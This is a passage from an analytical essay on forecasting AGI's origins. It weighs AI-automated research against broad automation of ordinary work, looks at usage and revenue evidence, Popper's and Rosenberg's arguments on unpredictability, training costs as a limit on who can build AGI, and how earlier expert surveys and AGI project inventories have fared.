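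Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the main case against the research view in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They accept that automating research and development (R&D) would be very valuable even if AI did nothing else, but they argue that it would not be AI's most valuable use.

Erdil and Barnett start with past growth in American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which averaged about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of that came from capital deepening, or giving workers more and better equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from growth in total factor productivity, the part that extra labour and equipment can't explain. Government statisticians attribute only 0.2 points of this to private R&D. Erdil and Barnett add roughly as much again for public R&D,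 which is a smaller part of spending but probably benefits more people. By this estimate, R&D accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. Better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

Erdil and Barnett expect most of the gains from AI to come from doing ordinary jobs rather than R&D. When an economy gets 1% more labour, output rises by about 0.6%, which they estimate is five times the effect of 1% more R&D. A company that does research also captures only part of the benefit, because competitors copy its discoveries, whereas a company that sells an automated bookkeeper gets paid for the bookkeeping.

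Their other main claim is that research is one of the harder jobs to automate. They took a standard list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which also included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and found that much of the work involved physical activity or long, complicated use of a computer. They argue that a system that could do all this could also do most other jobs, and would probably have taken over many of the simpler ones already.

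AI research might be an exception because it could set off Good's loop, but they doubt that the loop would get far. Researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Of the kinds of software they had studied, AI had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This is consistent with experiments mattering, but it doesn't show how much they matter.

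Whether a shortage of chips would limit AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is 1 or more, enough clever researchers could in principle make up for the shortage. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually sets a limit. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett borrow one of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, if researchers and chips start out equally important, an unlimited supply of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would speed up research only about fivefold. Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, however, and a different value would change the limit drastically.

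### How the answer depends on the share given to research

The effect of faster research on growth depends heavily on these estimates. If research explains *s* percentage points of yearly growth in output per hour, and AI makes all research *k* times as fast while everything else continues as before, that growth rises from 1.9 percent a year to 1.9 + *s* × (*k* − 1) percent.

For comparison, suppose AI does enough ordinary work to double the economy's effective labour over ten years. With Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.6, output would rise by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.52. That would add 4.2 percentage points to annual growth, bringing it to 6.1%.

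| Growth that research explains | Research 2 times as fast | 5 times | 10 times | Speed-up needed to reach 6.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points (Erdil and Barnett's estimate) | 2.3% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 11.5 times |
| 0.8 points (all growth in total factor productivity) | 2.7% | 5.1% | 9.1% | 6.3 times |
| 1.9 points (all growth in output per hour) | 3.8% | 9.5% | 19% | 3.2 times |

By their estimate, research would have to go more than eleven times as fast to match the gains from ordinary work. If a shortage of equipment limits the speed-up to fivefold, research produces smaller gains than ordinary work in the first two rows and larger gains only in the last. The last row is extreme, but some of the growth credited to equipment depends on research, because firms can buy better machines only after somebody has invented them.

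The calculation does not separate AI research from other research, and the distinction matters because AI research produces better AI for every other job. Suppose doubling the speed of AI research brought the doubling of labour in five years instead of ten. Ordinary work would then add 8.7 points a year instead of 4.2, provided that chips, electricity and customers kept up. An economist would credit the whole gain to automated labour, although AI research made it come sooner. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right that most of the value will come from ordinary work and still underrate the role of AI research in producing it.

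But their figures also suggest that while AI workers are scarce, they would add more to output in research than elsewhere. Labour in general has five times the effect on output that R&D has, but they note that the economy spends about 20 times as much on it as on R&D labour. An extra worker would therefore add roughly four times as much to output in research as elsewhere, or somewhat less if researchers need more equipment. Most of that benefit would go to other people, so it might not influence where a company puts its first AI workers.

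### Which use comes first

Critics of the essay mostly attacked its claim about timing. AI researchers run their experiments on computers, while medical scientists have to handle tissue and toxic chemicals. AI research is also lightly regulated, and AI companies understand it better than any other job and have years of their own records to train on. Researchers' high salaries give the companies another reason to automate AI research first, especially if early AI workers are expensive to run.

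AI research can also tolerate mistakes. A laboratory can test a hundred ideas and keep only the best one, but a hospital can't approach surgery that way, nor can a firm approach its tax returns that way. A model that is occasionally brilliant but often wrong could be useful in research long before anyone would trust it to do accounting.

Another reply is that the essay mostly compares a world where AI can do all of a researcher's job with one where it can't, but the loop can start much earlier, while AI does only part of the job. Erdil and Barnett considered this and pointed out that decades of better programming tools had sped up science only marginally. That was reasonable evidence in early 2025, when coding agents were new and not very good. METR's estimate is evidence against expecting the same pattern in AI research, since Anthropic's models appear to have improved much faster while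 people still ran the process.

Erdil and Barnett's point about chips has held up better. OpenAI says computing power already limits its research and may limit it more as other obstacles are removed. In August, security restrictions forced it to cut the computing power for one kind of training for its Astra models by 59% within a week. Its researchers shifted other models' work onto the chips, which offset about 85% of the cut. OpenAI found another use for the chips so quickly that it probably doesn't have many to spare. Critics reply that AI could also help design better chips, which would create a second loop. Erdil and Barnett agree that AI could speed up chip production, but only if companies used it throughout the supply chain, which would require the broad automation they predict.

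Some critics also object to comparing the two uses by economic value, because a country that automated research on chips, weapons and cyber attacks might gain more power than one that automated its offices, even if its economy grew less. If governments start to direct AI development, they may put research first regardless of how much it adds to growth. So far, though, private companies have built the leading models, and they have to raise money to do so.

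### Which use pays

Most of the detailed evidence on what people do with AI comes from the companies that sell it. For a January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) had its model Claude answer a fixed set of questions about anonymised conversations from November 2025. The conversations came from its chat service and its programming interface (API), which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks in the chat service, but the ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations, and most of those involved coding. An earlier report in the series, covered in eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, put coding at 36% of use in the chat service and 44% through the API. In nearly eight out of ten business interactions, the customer handed over the whole task instead of working through it with Claude.

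People use even Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, for more than writing code. Anthropic had a model sort interactive Claude Code sessions by purpose, and checked the results against automatic records of whether any code had changed. Operating software made up 17% of sessions, planning or exploring 14%, and analysis or prose 13%. For *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, Anthropic and a research partner surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 and found that 57% of organisations used agents for multi-step work, although Anthropic sells agents and so isn't a neutral surveyor.

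OpenAI, by contrast, reported in September 2025 that about 70% of messages from ordinary ChatGPT users were unrelated to work. A year later, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that it had more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers. The company earns money from advertising, subscriptions and usage fees, but she didn't say how much comes from each.

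Conversation counts also don't show which uses bring in the most money. Someone who asks for a recipe may pay nothing, while a coding agent that works for hours can run up a large bill. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Since so much of Claude's use is coding, paid programming work is probably a large part of the increase, though the revenue figures alone can't prove it.

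Friar writes that revenue funds research and that customers' needs help guide it. Funding and helping to guide research is close to what "driving use" means, so this evidence suggests that ordinary work, more than AI research, is the driving use at present.

But AI research also pays, though less visibly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, helped rewrite the software that runs the company's models for customers, and cut the cost of running them by 20%. OpenAI keeps that saving as long as its rivals don't find the same tricks. Anthropic seems to see its own discoveries the same way, since it told METR it was redacting information that could speed up other developers. Erdil and Barnett are right that research benefits leak to competitors, but AI companies try hard to prevent this.

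Besides its revenue, OpenAI has money from investors, who cover its losses because they expect much larger returns later. Some may expect those returns to come from office software, and others from an automated researcher. A forecaster can't tell from today's sales which of these expectations keeps them investing.

For now, AI developers hardly have to choose between building for AI research and building for ordinary work. The agent a bank buys to fix its software is much the same as the one an OpenAI researcher uses to set up an experiment, so better coding both brings in revenue and speeds up research. The first AGI is therefore most likely to develop from systems used for coding. Its first important use could still be AI research, particularly if Altman is right that OpenAI will have an AGI internally before anyone else can use it.

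AI research and ordinary work will compete for chips when a developer doesn't have enough for both. A company that expects more from research would raise its prices, limit its customers' use or delay a release to keep its own agents running, while one that expects more from ordinary work would make its researchers wait.

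## The argument that origins and uses cannot be foreseen

A forecast that the first AGI will come from a company trying to build one, and will develop from systems used for coding, assumes that no discovery before then will change either outcome. Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, argued that nobody can predict discoveries, or the part of history that depends on them. Nathan Rosenberg, an economist who studied the history of technology, argued that an invention's uses are hard to predict even once it works, and that its own inventors often misjudge them.

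### Popper's proof

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper attacked what he called historicism, the belief that scientific laws allow us to foretell the course of history. Marxism was his best-known target. He had worked out the main arguments by 1935, but came to think they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In his preface to the 1957 book he said he had since refuted it. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the proof, which in outline runs as follows:

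1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper defended it briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." If someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a full proof, and in 1982 he published a longer one, meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

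The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a study outline, lists three other reasons MacIntyre gave for thinking human affairs unpredictable. People can't be sure what they will decide later, they behave like players in a game with imperfect knowledge of each other, and accidents happen. All of this applies to a race between secretive companies, where an outsider may be unable to forecast a discovery that a company's staff made months ago. But MacIntyre thought some things stay predictable, including what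 people schedule, statistical regularities, and the ordinary workings of nature and society.

### What the proof rules out

Suppose AGI needs one idea that nobody has had yet, perhaps a way for a model to keep learning from its own work. Popper's argument means that nobody can state the idea in advance, since stating it would amount to having it. A forecaster can still say that somebody will probably find it, who is looking for it, and who could afford to use it. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that people who dragged heavy loads would welcome an easier way to move them. (Even that might have missed the first use, since potters may have had wheels before carters did.)

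Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the real example of television, which some people predicted at the beginning of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set.

The essay's main objection is that step 2 is true only by definition. By "future knowledge" Popper means knowledge that people will have later and don't have now, so nobody has it now. Suppose a professor tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's argument doesn't show that any important discoveries are still to come. Mises Wire expects that many are, but bases this on the evidence of the past, not on logic.

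People disagree about whether AGI requires a new idea. If larger versions of today's models, with better training and memory, turn out to be enough, forecasters wouldn't have to predict a discovery. Who comes first would depend on chips, money, data and engineering skill, and outsiders can observe at least some of these.

In the book's preface, Popper explicitly allows social theories to predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. If an AI system saves customers more than it costs, companies will tend to buy it. If a model costs billions of dollars to develop, few organisations will develop one. Popper's argument doesn't rule out either prediction, and both help with forecasting where AGI will come from. Some of his admirers have claimed more for the book than he did. Samuel Brittan, a British economics journalist, wrote in a review quoted by the publisher Routledge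 that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

The recent history of language models fits this division fairly well. Greg Brockman of OpenAI concedes that two years before Astra his field would have been wrong about how models would handle long tasks, the kind of surprise Popper had in mind. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the leading developers then and still are, so someone who completely failed to foresee the new technique could still have named the right companies.

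Popper's argument would matter more if AI systems took over most research, because forecasts made with today's ideas go out of date sooner when knowledge grows faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that conceptual advances are even harder to predict than new technologies, and that a burst of them could overturn how people think about the problems AI raises.

### Inventors who misjudged their own inventions

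Popper's argument is about knowledge that nobody has yet. Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), was more interested in what happens after an invention works. Rosenberg thought that a new set of uncertainties begins at that point, and gave examples from some of the most important technologies of the past two centuries. Economists had tended to assume that the big uncertainties were over by then and that imitators could simply follow.

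The laser came out of pure research and wasn't an obvious replacement for anything. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in it, recalled that the patent department at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone system, at first refused to patent it. The lawyers explained that light waves had never been important in communications, so the invention had little to do with telephones. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. In 1988 the first fibre-optic one, which carries laser light through glass, could carry 40,000, and within a few years new cables could carry nearly 1.5 million. The lawyers' mistake is understandable, because they would also have had to foresee improvements in optical fibre, which existed in the early 1960s but was too primitive for telephone traffic.

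Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry messages where nobody could run a wire, such as between ships or from ship to shore. He expected his customers to be steamship companies, navies and newspapers sending private messages. When somebody first proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons, because only preachers regularly addressed a mass public. The market that developed was for news, music and entertainment in every home, almost the opposite of what Marconi had pictured.

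Around 1949, people expected computers to be useful for rapid calculation in a few scientific and data-processing jobs. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea that there would be a large market for them. Rosenberg thinks Watson wasn't far wrong about the machines of the day. ENIAC, one of the first, filled a room more than 100 feet long and relied on 18,000 vacuum tubes working at the same time. Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. As late as 1956, Howard Aiken, a Harvard computing pioneer, said that if a machine designed to solve differential equations turned out to suit a department store's billing, it would be the most amazing coincidence he had ever encountered. The same machine could in fact be adapted to both jobs.

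Rosenberg suggests that "ignorance" may be a better word than "uncertainty" for cases like the laser and the computer, because decision-makers could not estimate, even roughly, the odds of each possible use. If forecasters are in the same position with AGI, a 30% chance assigned to some future use is only a guess.

### Why a technology with many uses is harder

The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines, and for a long time people thought of it only as a pump. Improvements made it useful in textile factories and iron mills, then on railways and ships, and later for generating electricity. The inventors draining British coal mines could hardly have foreseen these uses, because many of them depended on what people in other industries invented afterwards. To forecast all the uses of a technology like this, one would have to forecast all the inventions those uses depend on.

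Reorganising work around a new technology can also take decades. Dynamos, which generate electricity, came into use in the early 1880s, but electrification didn't add much to measured productivity growth in American factories until the 1920s. Owners had to redesign the whole factory to get the full benefit, and those whose buildings were still in good condition were in no hurry to do so.

AGI's possible uses would be even more varied, and many would depend on laws, robots, or kinds of companies that don't exist yet. A detailed forecast of AGI's main uses twenty years after its arrival deserves very little trust.

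However, Rosenberg's cases are mostly about later uses, and several of the inventors were right about the first use. Steam engines pumped water out of mines, ships used Marconi's radio, and early computers did scientific calculations. Rosenberg also complains that *The New York Times* suggested nothing better for the transistor than hearing aids, but hearing aids were among the first products to use it.

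An invention's first use is easier to forecast than its later uses because it has to work with a primitive version of the invention and with whatever else already exists, which leaves fewer possibilities. The laser is an exception, as nobody designed it to solve a particular problem. Language models already have paying customers, and developers already use them for research. A forecast that the first AGI will initially be used for coding or AI research is therefore safer than Rosenberg's examples first suggest. The use that drives AGI's development is also easier to forecast than its eventual uses, because that development has to be funded before AGI exists.

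### Whether the cases are typical

Some people did foresee uses that others missed. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little education, imagined radio bringing news and music into every household, and after the First World War he helped make this happen as the leader of the American company RCA. But to benefit from his foresight, a forecaster at the time would have had to know that Sarnoff was a better guide to radio than its inventor.

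The home video recorder is a better counterexample. Its American pioneers, RCA and Ampex, first thought of it as equipment for television stations, but some American and Japanese developers recognised that households could be a much larger market. RCA and Ampex gave up before they had a truly usable product, while Matsushita and Sony kept going and made thousands of small improvements. According to Rosenberg, the crucial difference was that manufacturing experience made the Japanese companies confident they could reduce the cost and improve performance. Developers in both countries knew what the use would be, and the hard part was forecasting who would succeed.

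The economist Luc Soete, whose comments appear alongside Rosenberg's paper, wondered whether Rosenberg's examples were typical, since historians may take an interest in certain technologies because their effects were surprising. He wanted to see a full list of the major technologies of the past two centuries before drawing conclusions. He also doubted that all research is equally uncertain. Finding a new drug involves a lot of trial and error, but designing the next generation of chips often means continuing with a known approach, such as making the parts smaller.

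In *Not even wrong*, Evans identifies a similar problem with stories about inventions that people laughed at. People dismissed aircraft, telephones and personal computers as toys, but plenty of other things that looked like useless toys stayed useless. We therefore can't infer from people's mistake about aircraft whether they are wrong about the next thing they laugh at.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who also commented on Rosenberg's paper, took a middle position that he called "bounded contingency": technological history could have gone many ways, but only within limits. Biologists, similarly, can't predict which species will evolve next, but they can predict that a 300-pound insect wouldn't survive. Mokyr added that narrowing down the possibilities does not amount to prediction. That is true if a prediction has to name a single outcome, but ruling out a possible builder of AGI still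 helps a forecaster who is assigning probabilities to each candidate.

### How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Studies that score whole collections of forecasts avoid part of Soete's objection, because they count hits as well as misses. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) assessed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making organisation, he used a panel of eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. This is a poor result for forecasts labelled "very likely", although accuracy varied widely between fields, and forecasts about computers and communication did especially well.

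In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had experts assess forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020, and found an average accuracy of 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies were significantly more accurate than those about physical ones. In 89% of cases, the forecast named a research direction that had materialised or still looked promising twenty years later. Counting directions that still looked promising is generous, since a technology can look promising for a very long time without materialising.

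*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, though the data did not show why. Soete's point about known paths of improvement could be part of the reason.

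Forecasters tend to score higher when they grade their own forecasts. Hinesight, a futurist's blog, reports that its author, his colleagues and another futurist rated their own forecasts about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his. Albright's panel rated Kahn and Wiener's forecasts much lower. The figures aren't directly comparable because the forecasts were different, but independent judges are clearly preferable.

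Even the independent studies are weak evidence. When Open Philanthropy looked for systematic evaluations of long-range forecasts, it found only a few, all with serious limitations. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge, and the information needed to check others is hard to find. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. An accuracy of 0.76 could be impressive or not, depending on how obvious the predictions were.

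The studies are still evidence against the view that long-range forecasters know nothing, especially about computing. But they mostly assess predictions of whether and when a technology would appear. A forecaster could get full marks for predicting pocket telephones without naming any company that would make them or foreseeing that people would use them to order taxis. The studies therefore give some reason to trust forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but much less reason to trust forecasts of who will build it first or what people will eventually use it for.

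### The cost of training

Even if nobody can foresee the missing idea or the eventual uses, the list of possible builders may be short, because training the most capable models is expensive. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, buying 100,000 would cost $3 billion, before paying for buildings or electricity. Renting them for a single 100-day training run, at an assumed $2.50 an hour each, would cost $600 million. The developer would also need to pay its researchers and run many experiments to find out what to train.

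This is probably the best reply to the claim that AGI's origin is unforeseeable. Its only premises are that the first AGI will need training on roughly this scale or larger and that few organisations can afford it. A forecaster doesn't need to know how AGI will work or what people will use it for.

The reply can still hold after a surprise discovery, as long as the discovery needs large computers to be useful. If a university laboratory finds the next idea as important as the transformer, the laboratory may well publish it, as Google did, or its researchers may leave for a company that has the chips to try it properly.

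A forecaster might think there is a 60% chance that AGI needs a major new idea, and give the five best-funded developers a combined 95% chance of being first if no new idea is needed and 70% if one is. Their overall chance is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70, or 80%. Not knowing whether a new idea is needed, or what it would be, makes the forecast less certain but still useful, though it does not identify which of the five will be first.

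The list can also change. A 2016 list of the richest technology companies would have included Google but not Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. A new company can join the list if it persuades investors to pay for the computers. The cost of training is therefore a better guide to who could build AGI in the next two or three years than to who could build it in the next fifteen.

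The argument would fail if someone found a cheap new method, such as one that produced the compact learner Joscha Bach expects. If a few hundred processors were enough to train an AGI, thousands of companies and universities could do it, and cost would hardly narrow the list. The richest developers might soon overtake the inventor by using the same method on more processors, but they would not have been first. DeepSeek's models were cheap by American standards, but very few organisations could have matched its parent fund's stock of processors, so the models do not prove that this has already happened, as is sometimes claimed.

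Copied model weights would also weaken the argument. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without paying to train it. A government or criminal group could steal them, and some developers publish theirs. Somebody who copied a model that falls slightly short of AGI could take the last step before its developer does, if that step is cheap, though copying a finished AGI wouldn't change who built it first.

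Nvidia's AVO suggests how this might happen even without copied weights, since its gains on the puzzle games came from software added around Anthropic's model. The large developers have an advantage in finding such additions because they can test them on models they haven't released. But if the last step to AGI is an addition of this kind, a customer renting a model could find it before they do.

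## What earlier forecasts said and how they have fared

Three small surveys between 2009 and 2013 bear on where AGI will first arise, and in 2017 and 2020 researchers listed the projects that were trying to build it. Most of the specialists who answered the 2009 survey, at an AGI conference, doubted that even a massive increase in funding would have a big payoff, but the cost of training now limits which organisations could build the first AGI. Much of this earlier work can now be checked against events, though only provisionally while people disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

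### The surveys and who answered them

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington in March 2009. Eleven worked or studied at universities, six of them as doctoral students, and all but four of the 21 were doing AI research. The survey covered timing, funding, technical approaches and the dangers of different developers.

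*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an informal poll at a machine intelligence conference in January 2011. The poll received 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%, mostly from philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers. It was the only one of the three surveys with a direct question about what type of organisation would first build a human-level machine intelligence.

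In the largest survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most. They invited 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They invited attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in AI. Response rates ranged from 65% for the AGI conferences to 10% for the Greek association.

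The 21, 35 and 170 experts in these surveys were not chosen at random. With random samples, an even split would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way for 21 experts, 17 for 35, and under 8 for 170. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out that people who attend an AGI conference are probably much more optimistic than most about how soon AGI will arrive. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that some of their respondents came in groups that presumably shared views, so their 35 forms may represent fewer than 35 independent opinions.

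Müller and Bostrom's results show how much the choice of respondents can matter. In the AGI conference group, 46% picked whole brain emulation as one of the most promising approaches, while none of the highly cited authors did. The AGI group also supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so its opinions weigh heavily in the combined figures.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 people who had had a paper accepted at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. The questions were about which organisations they trusted to manage AI, not who would build AGI first.

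Small, self-selected samples can show that some informed people held a view or disagreed with one another, but not how common a view was among experts. Even a perfect survey would show only what experts believed, and they could all be wrong.

### The project inventories

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who had helped run the AGI-09 survey, later tried to list every active AGI project. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. The institute doesn't appear to have published a later edition.

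Most of the increase came from better searching. The 2020 team also searched Crunchbase, a company database, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so the first inventory had missed 25. Only one of those, the company Graphen, was even medium-sized.

| Type of institution | 2017, first list | 2017, after the wider search | 2020 |
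|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| University | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Company with public shareholders | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-profit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The columns add up to more than their totals because a few projects belonged to two types of institution. By 2020, for instance, OpenAI was both a non-profit and a private company.

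Both inventories ranked OpenAI and DeepMind among the largest projects. The other large projects in 2020 were Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, two Swiss-based efforts to simulate brains. The European Commission had committed about $1 billion to the Human Brain Project over ten years, about the same amount that OpenAI's founders had announced in pledges. Neither brain project has produced a leading AI model, so a reader could not have known from size and funding alone which of the four to watch.

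Still, size was a much better guide than the number of projects. Giving all 72 projects equal odds of success would have put the combined chance for OpenAI and DeepMind at less than 3%, while giving equal odds to only the four largest would have put it at 50%. Fitzgerald and colleagues made neither forecast. They treated size as a rough and possibly misleading sign of a project's ability to build AGI, and thought that a small, underfunded group might get lucky.

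They also left out most deep learning, the training of large neural networks used to build today's leading models. They included a project that did only deep learning if it explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They reasoned that the other deep learning projects were too numerous to examine one by one and would have dominated the results.

This rule excluded Google Brain, which the team considered too focused on narrow AI. Some of the researchers who introduced the transformer had worked at Google Brain, which is now part of Google DeepMind. The team also searched for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon and Apple and found none. Alibaba has since developed Qwen, a widely used family of language models. Anthropic was missing because its founders were still at OpenAI or had only just left.

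The inventories featured OpenAI and DeepMind prominently but gave too little weight to the method that put them ahead. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that the landscape would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning.

Their rule about stated aims was useful in 2020, when few deep-learning groups said they wanted to build AGI, because it singled out OpenAI and DeepMind. Even then, the team found 39 additional projects that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little sign of doing so. The rule would be less useful today. By October 2025, AGI had gone from a fringe idea to a rallying cry for the leading labs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025). A forecaster now would do better to start from something like Anthony Aguirre's much shorter list of companies that say they intend to build AGI or superintelligence,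 which includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### What can be scored

One question in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 poll, whose answer is now undisputed, asked how likely it was that Watson, an IBM computer, would beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. The Brier score measures the squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, summed over the possible outcomes, so lower is better. The median forecast scores 2 × 0.355², or 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a forecast of 50%. The group did fairly well, but the question was about a narrow contest only weeks away.

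No comparable result exists for AGI. Four academics at the University of California San Diego have argued in *Nature* that AGI is already here, according to Erika Johnson of the same university, but it isn't here under a strict reading of Google DeepMind's ten-faculty standard. Until people agree on whether AGI has arrived, today's frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable models, can only be a proxy for whoever builds it first.

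The dispute over whether AGI has arrived matters less for broad questions about who builds it first and how. The systems that people seriously propose as the first AGI are nearly all large language models from American-owned companies, or software built around one. If AGI has arrived by any of the usual definitions, an American-owned company built it using deep learning. If it hasn't, a university or an army could still build it first, or it could come from a completely different method, which would change the forecasts' scores.

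### Companies, universities or the military

The form at the 2011 conference asked respondents to assign a probability to each of six choices: industry, academia, military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, and "other". Industry, academia and the military generally received the most, with no statistically significant difference between them. Under "other", respondents suggested the finance industry and an accident in a narrow AI project, four years before the LessWrong discussion of similar ideas.

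With only 35 forms, the poll could detect only a large difference, so the lack of a significant one doesn't show that respondents thought the three equally likely. For example, if the difference between each respondent's figures for industry and academia had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the average difference would have to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant on a standard test.

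If today's frontier developers are a guide, industry was the right answer, and the respondents gave it too little probability. Sandberg and Bostrom published a plot of the answers instead of the figures, so the forecast can't be scored exactly. If a company comes first, a forecaster who gave a third each to industry, academia and the military would get a Brier score of 0.67 (lower is better), and one who spread the probability evenly over all six choices would get 0.83. Ruling out three of the choices would therefore have helped only a little.

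The respondents were more successful in expecting a large organisation to win, although neither DeepMind nor OpenAI began as one, and both grew by attracting money and computers from bigger companies. DeepMind could reasonably have been called a "small independent group" in 2010, a few months before the poll.

There was some historical basis for expecting the military to be first. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked forecasters and policy experts whether the American government would lead a project to build advanced AI, and gave them data on past projects. In that data, the government had led 78% of megaprojects and 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of past AI developments. Forecasts based on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings would therefore have overestimated the government's part in AI.

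By 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues had found direct evidence against a military lead. Only nine of the 72 projects had military connections, mostly funding for basic research, and there was no public sign that any military was pursuing AGI for a major strategic purpose. They couldn't rule out a secret project. Governments now take more interest, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI sovereignty as a central principle of new AI laws and national strategies. A government could also take over a company's project, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggested might happen if a breakthrough looked strategically important.

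The AGI-09 survey also covered types of developer, but only how dangerous each would be if it built AGI first, so the answers can't be scored as a forecast of who would be first. The 21 respondents estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if an open-source project, the American military or a profit-seeking company built the first AGI able to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass as human in conversation. Four put the chance above 60% for all three developers. Four gave the same figure for each developer, and the other 17 thought the developer would make a difference but disagreed about which was the most dangerous.

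Respondents to the survey in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) were asked how much sooner AGI would arrive if the field received $100 billion a year, though AI Impacts notes that a typo turned this into $1 billion for some people. Their estimates moved by only a few years. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, and some feared that the funding would divert scholars into making money and administration. Respondents were especially sceptical of concentrating the money on a few approaches.

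Since then, companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a single approach, and the developers that spent heavily on it are ahead. The respondents seem to have pictured the money paying for more scholars, but much of it went on chips. As late as 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that AGI could be developed anywhere with enough talent and "modest computing resources", but OpenAI used far more than that to train Astra. The sceptics may still be right if AGI needs a theoretical breakthrough that this spending hasn't produced, but they did not foresee how much progress it would bring without one.

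### Country

None of the three surveys asked which country would develop AGI first. Of the 72 projects in the 2020 inventory, 32 were led from the United States, five from China and four from Britain. The large American share fits the present position of OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, but project counts are as crude a guide to countries as they are to companies.

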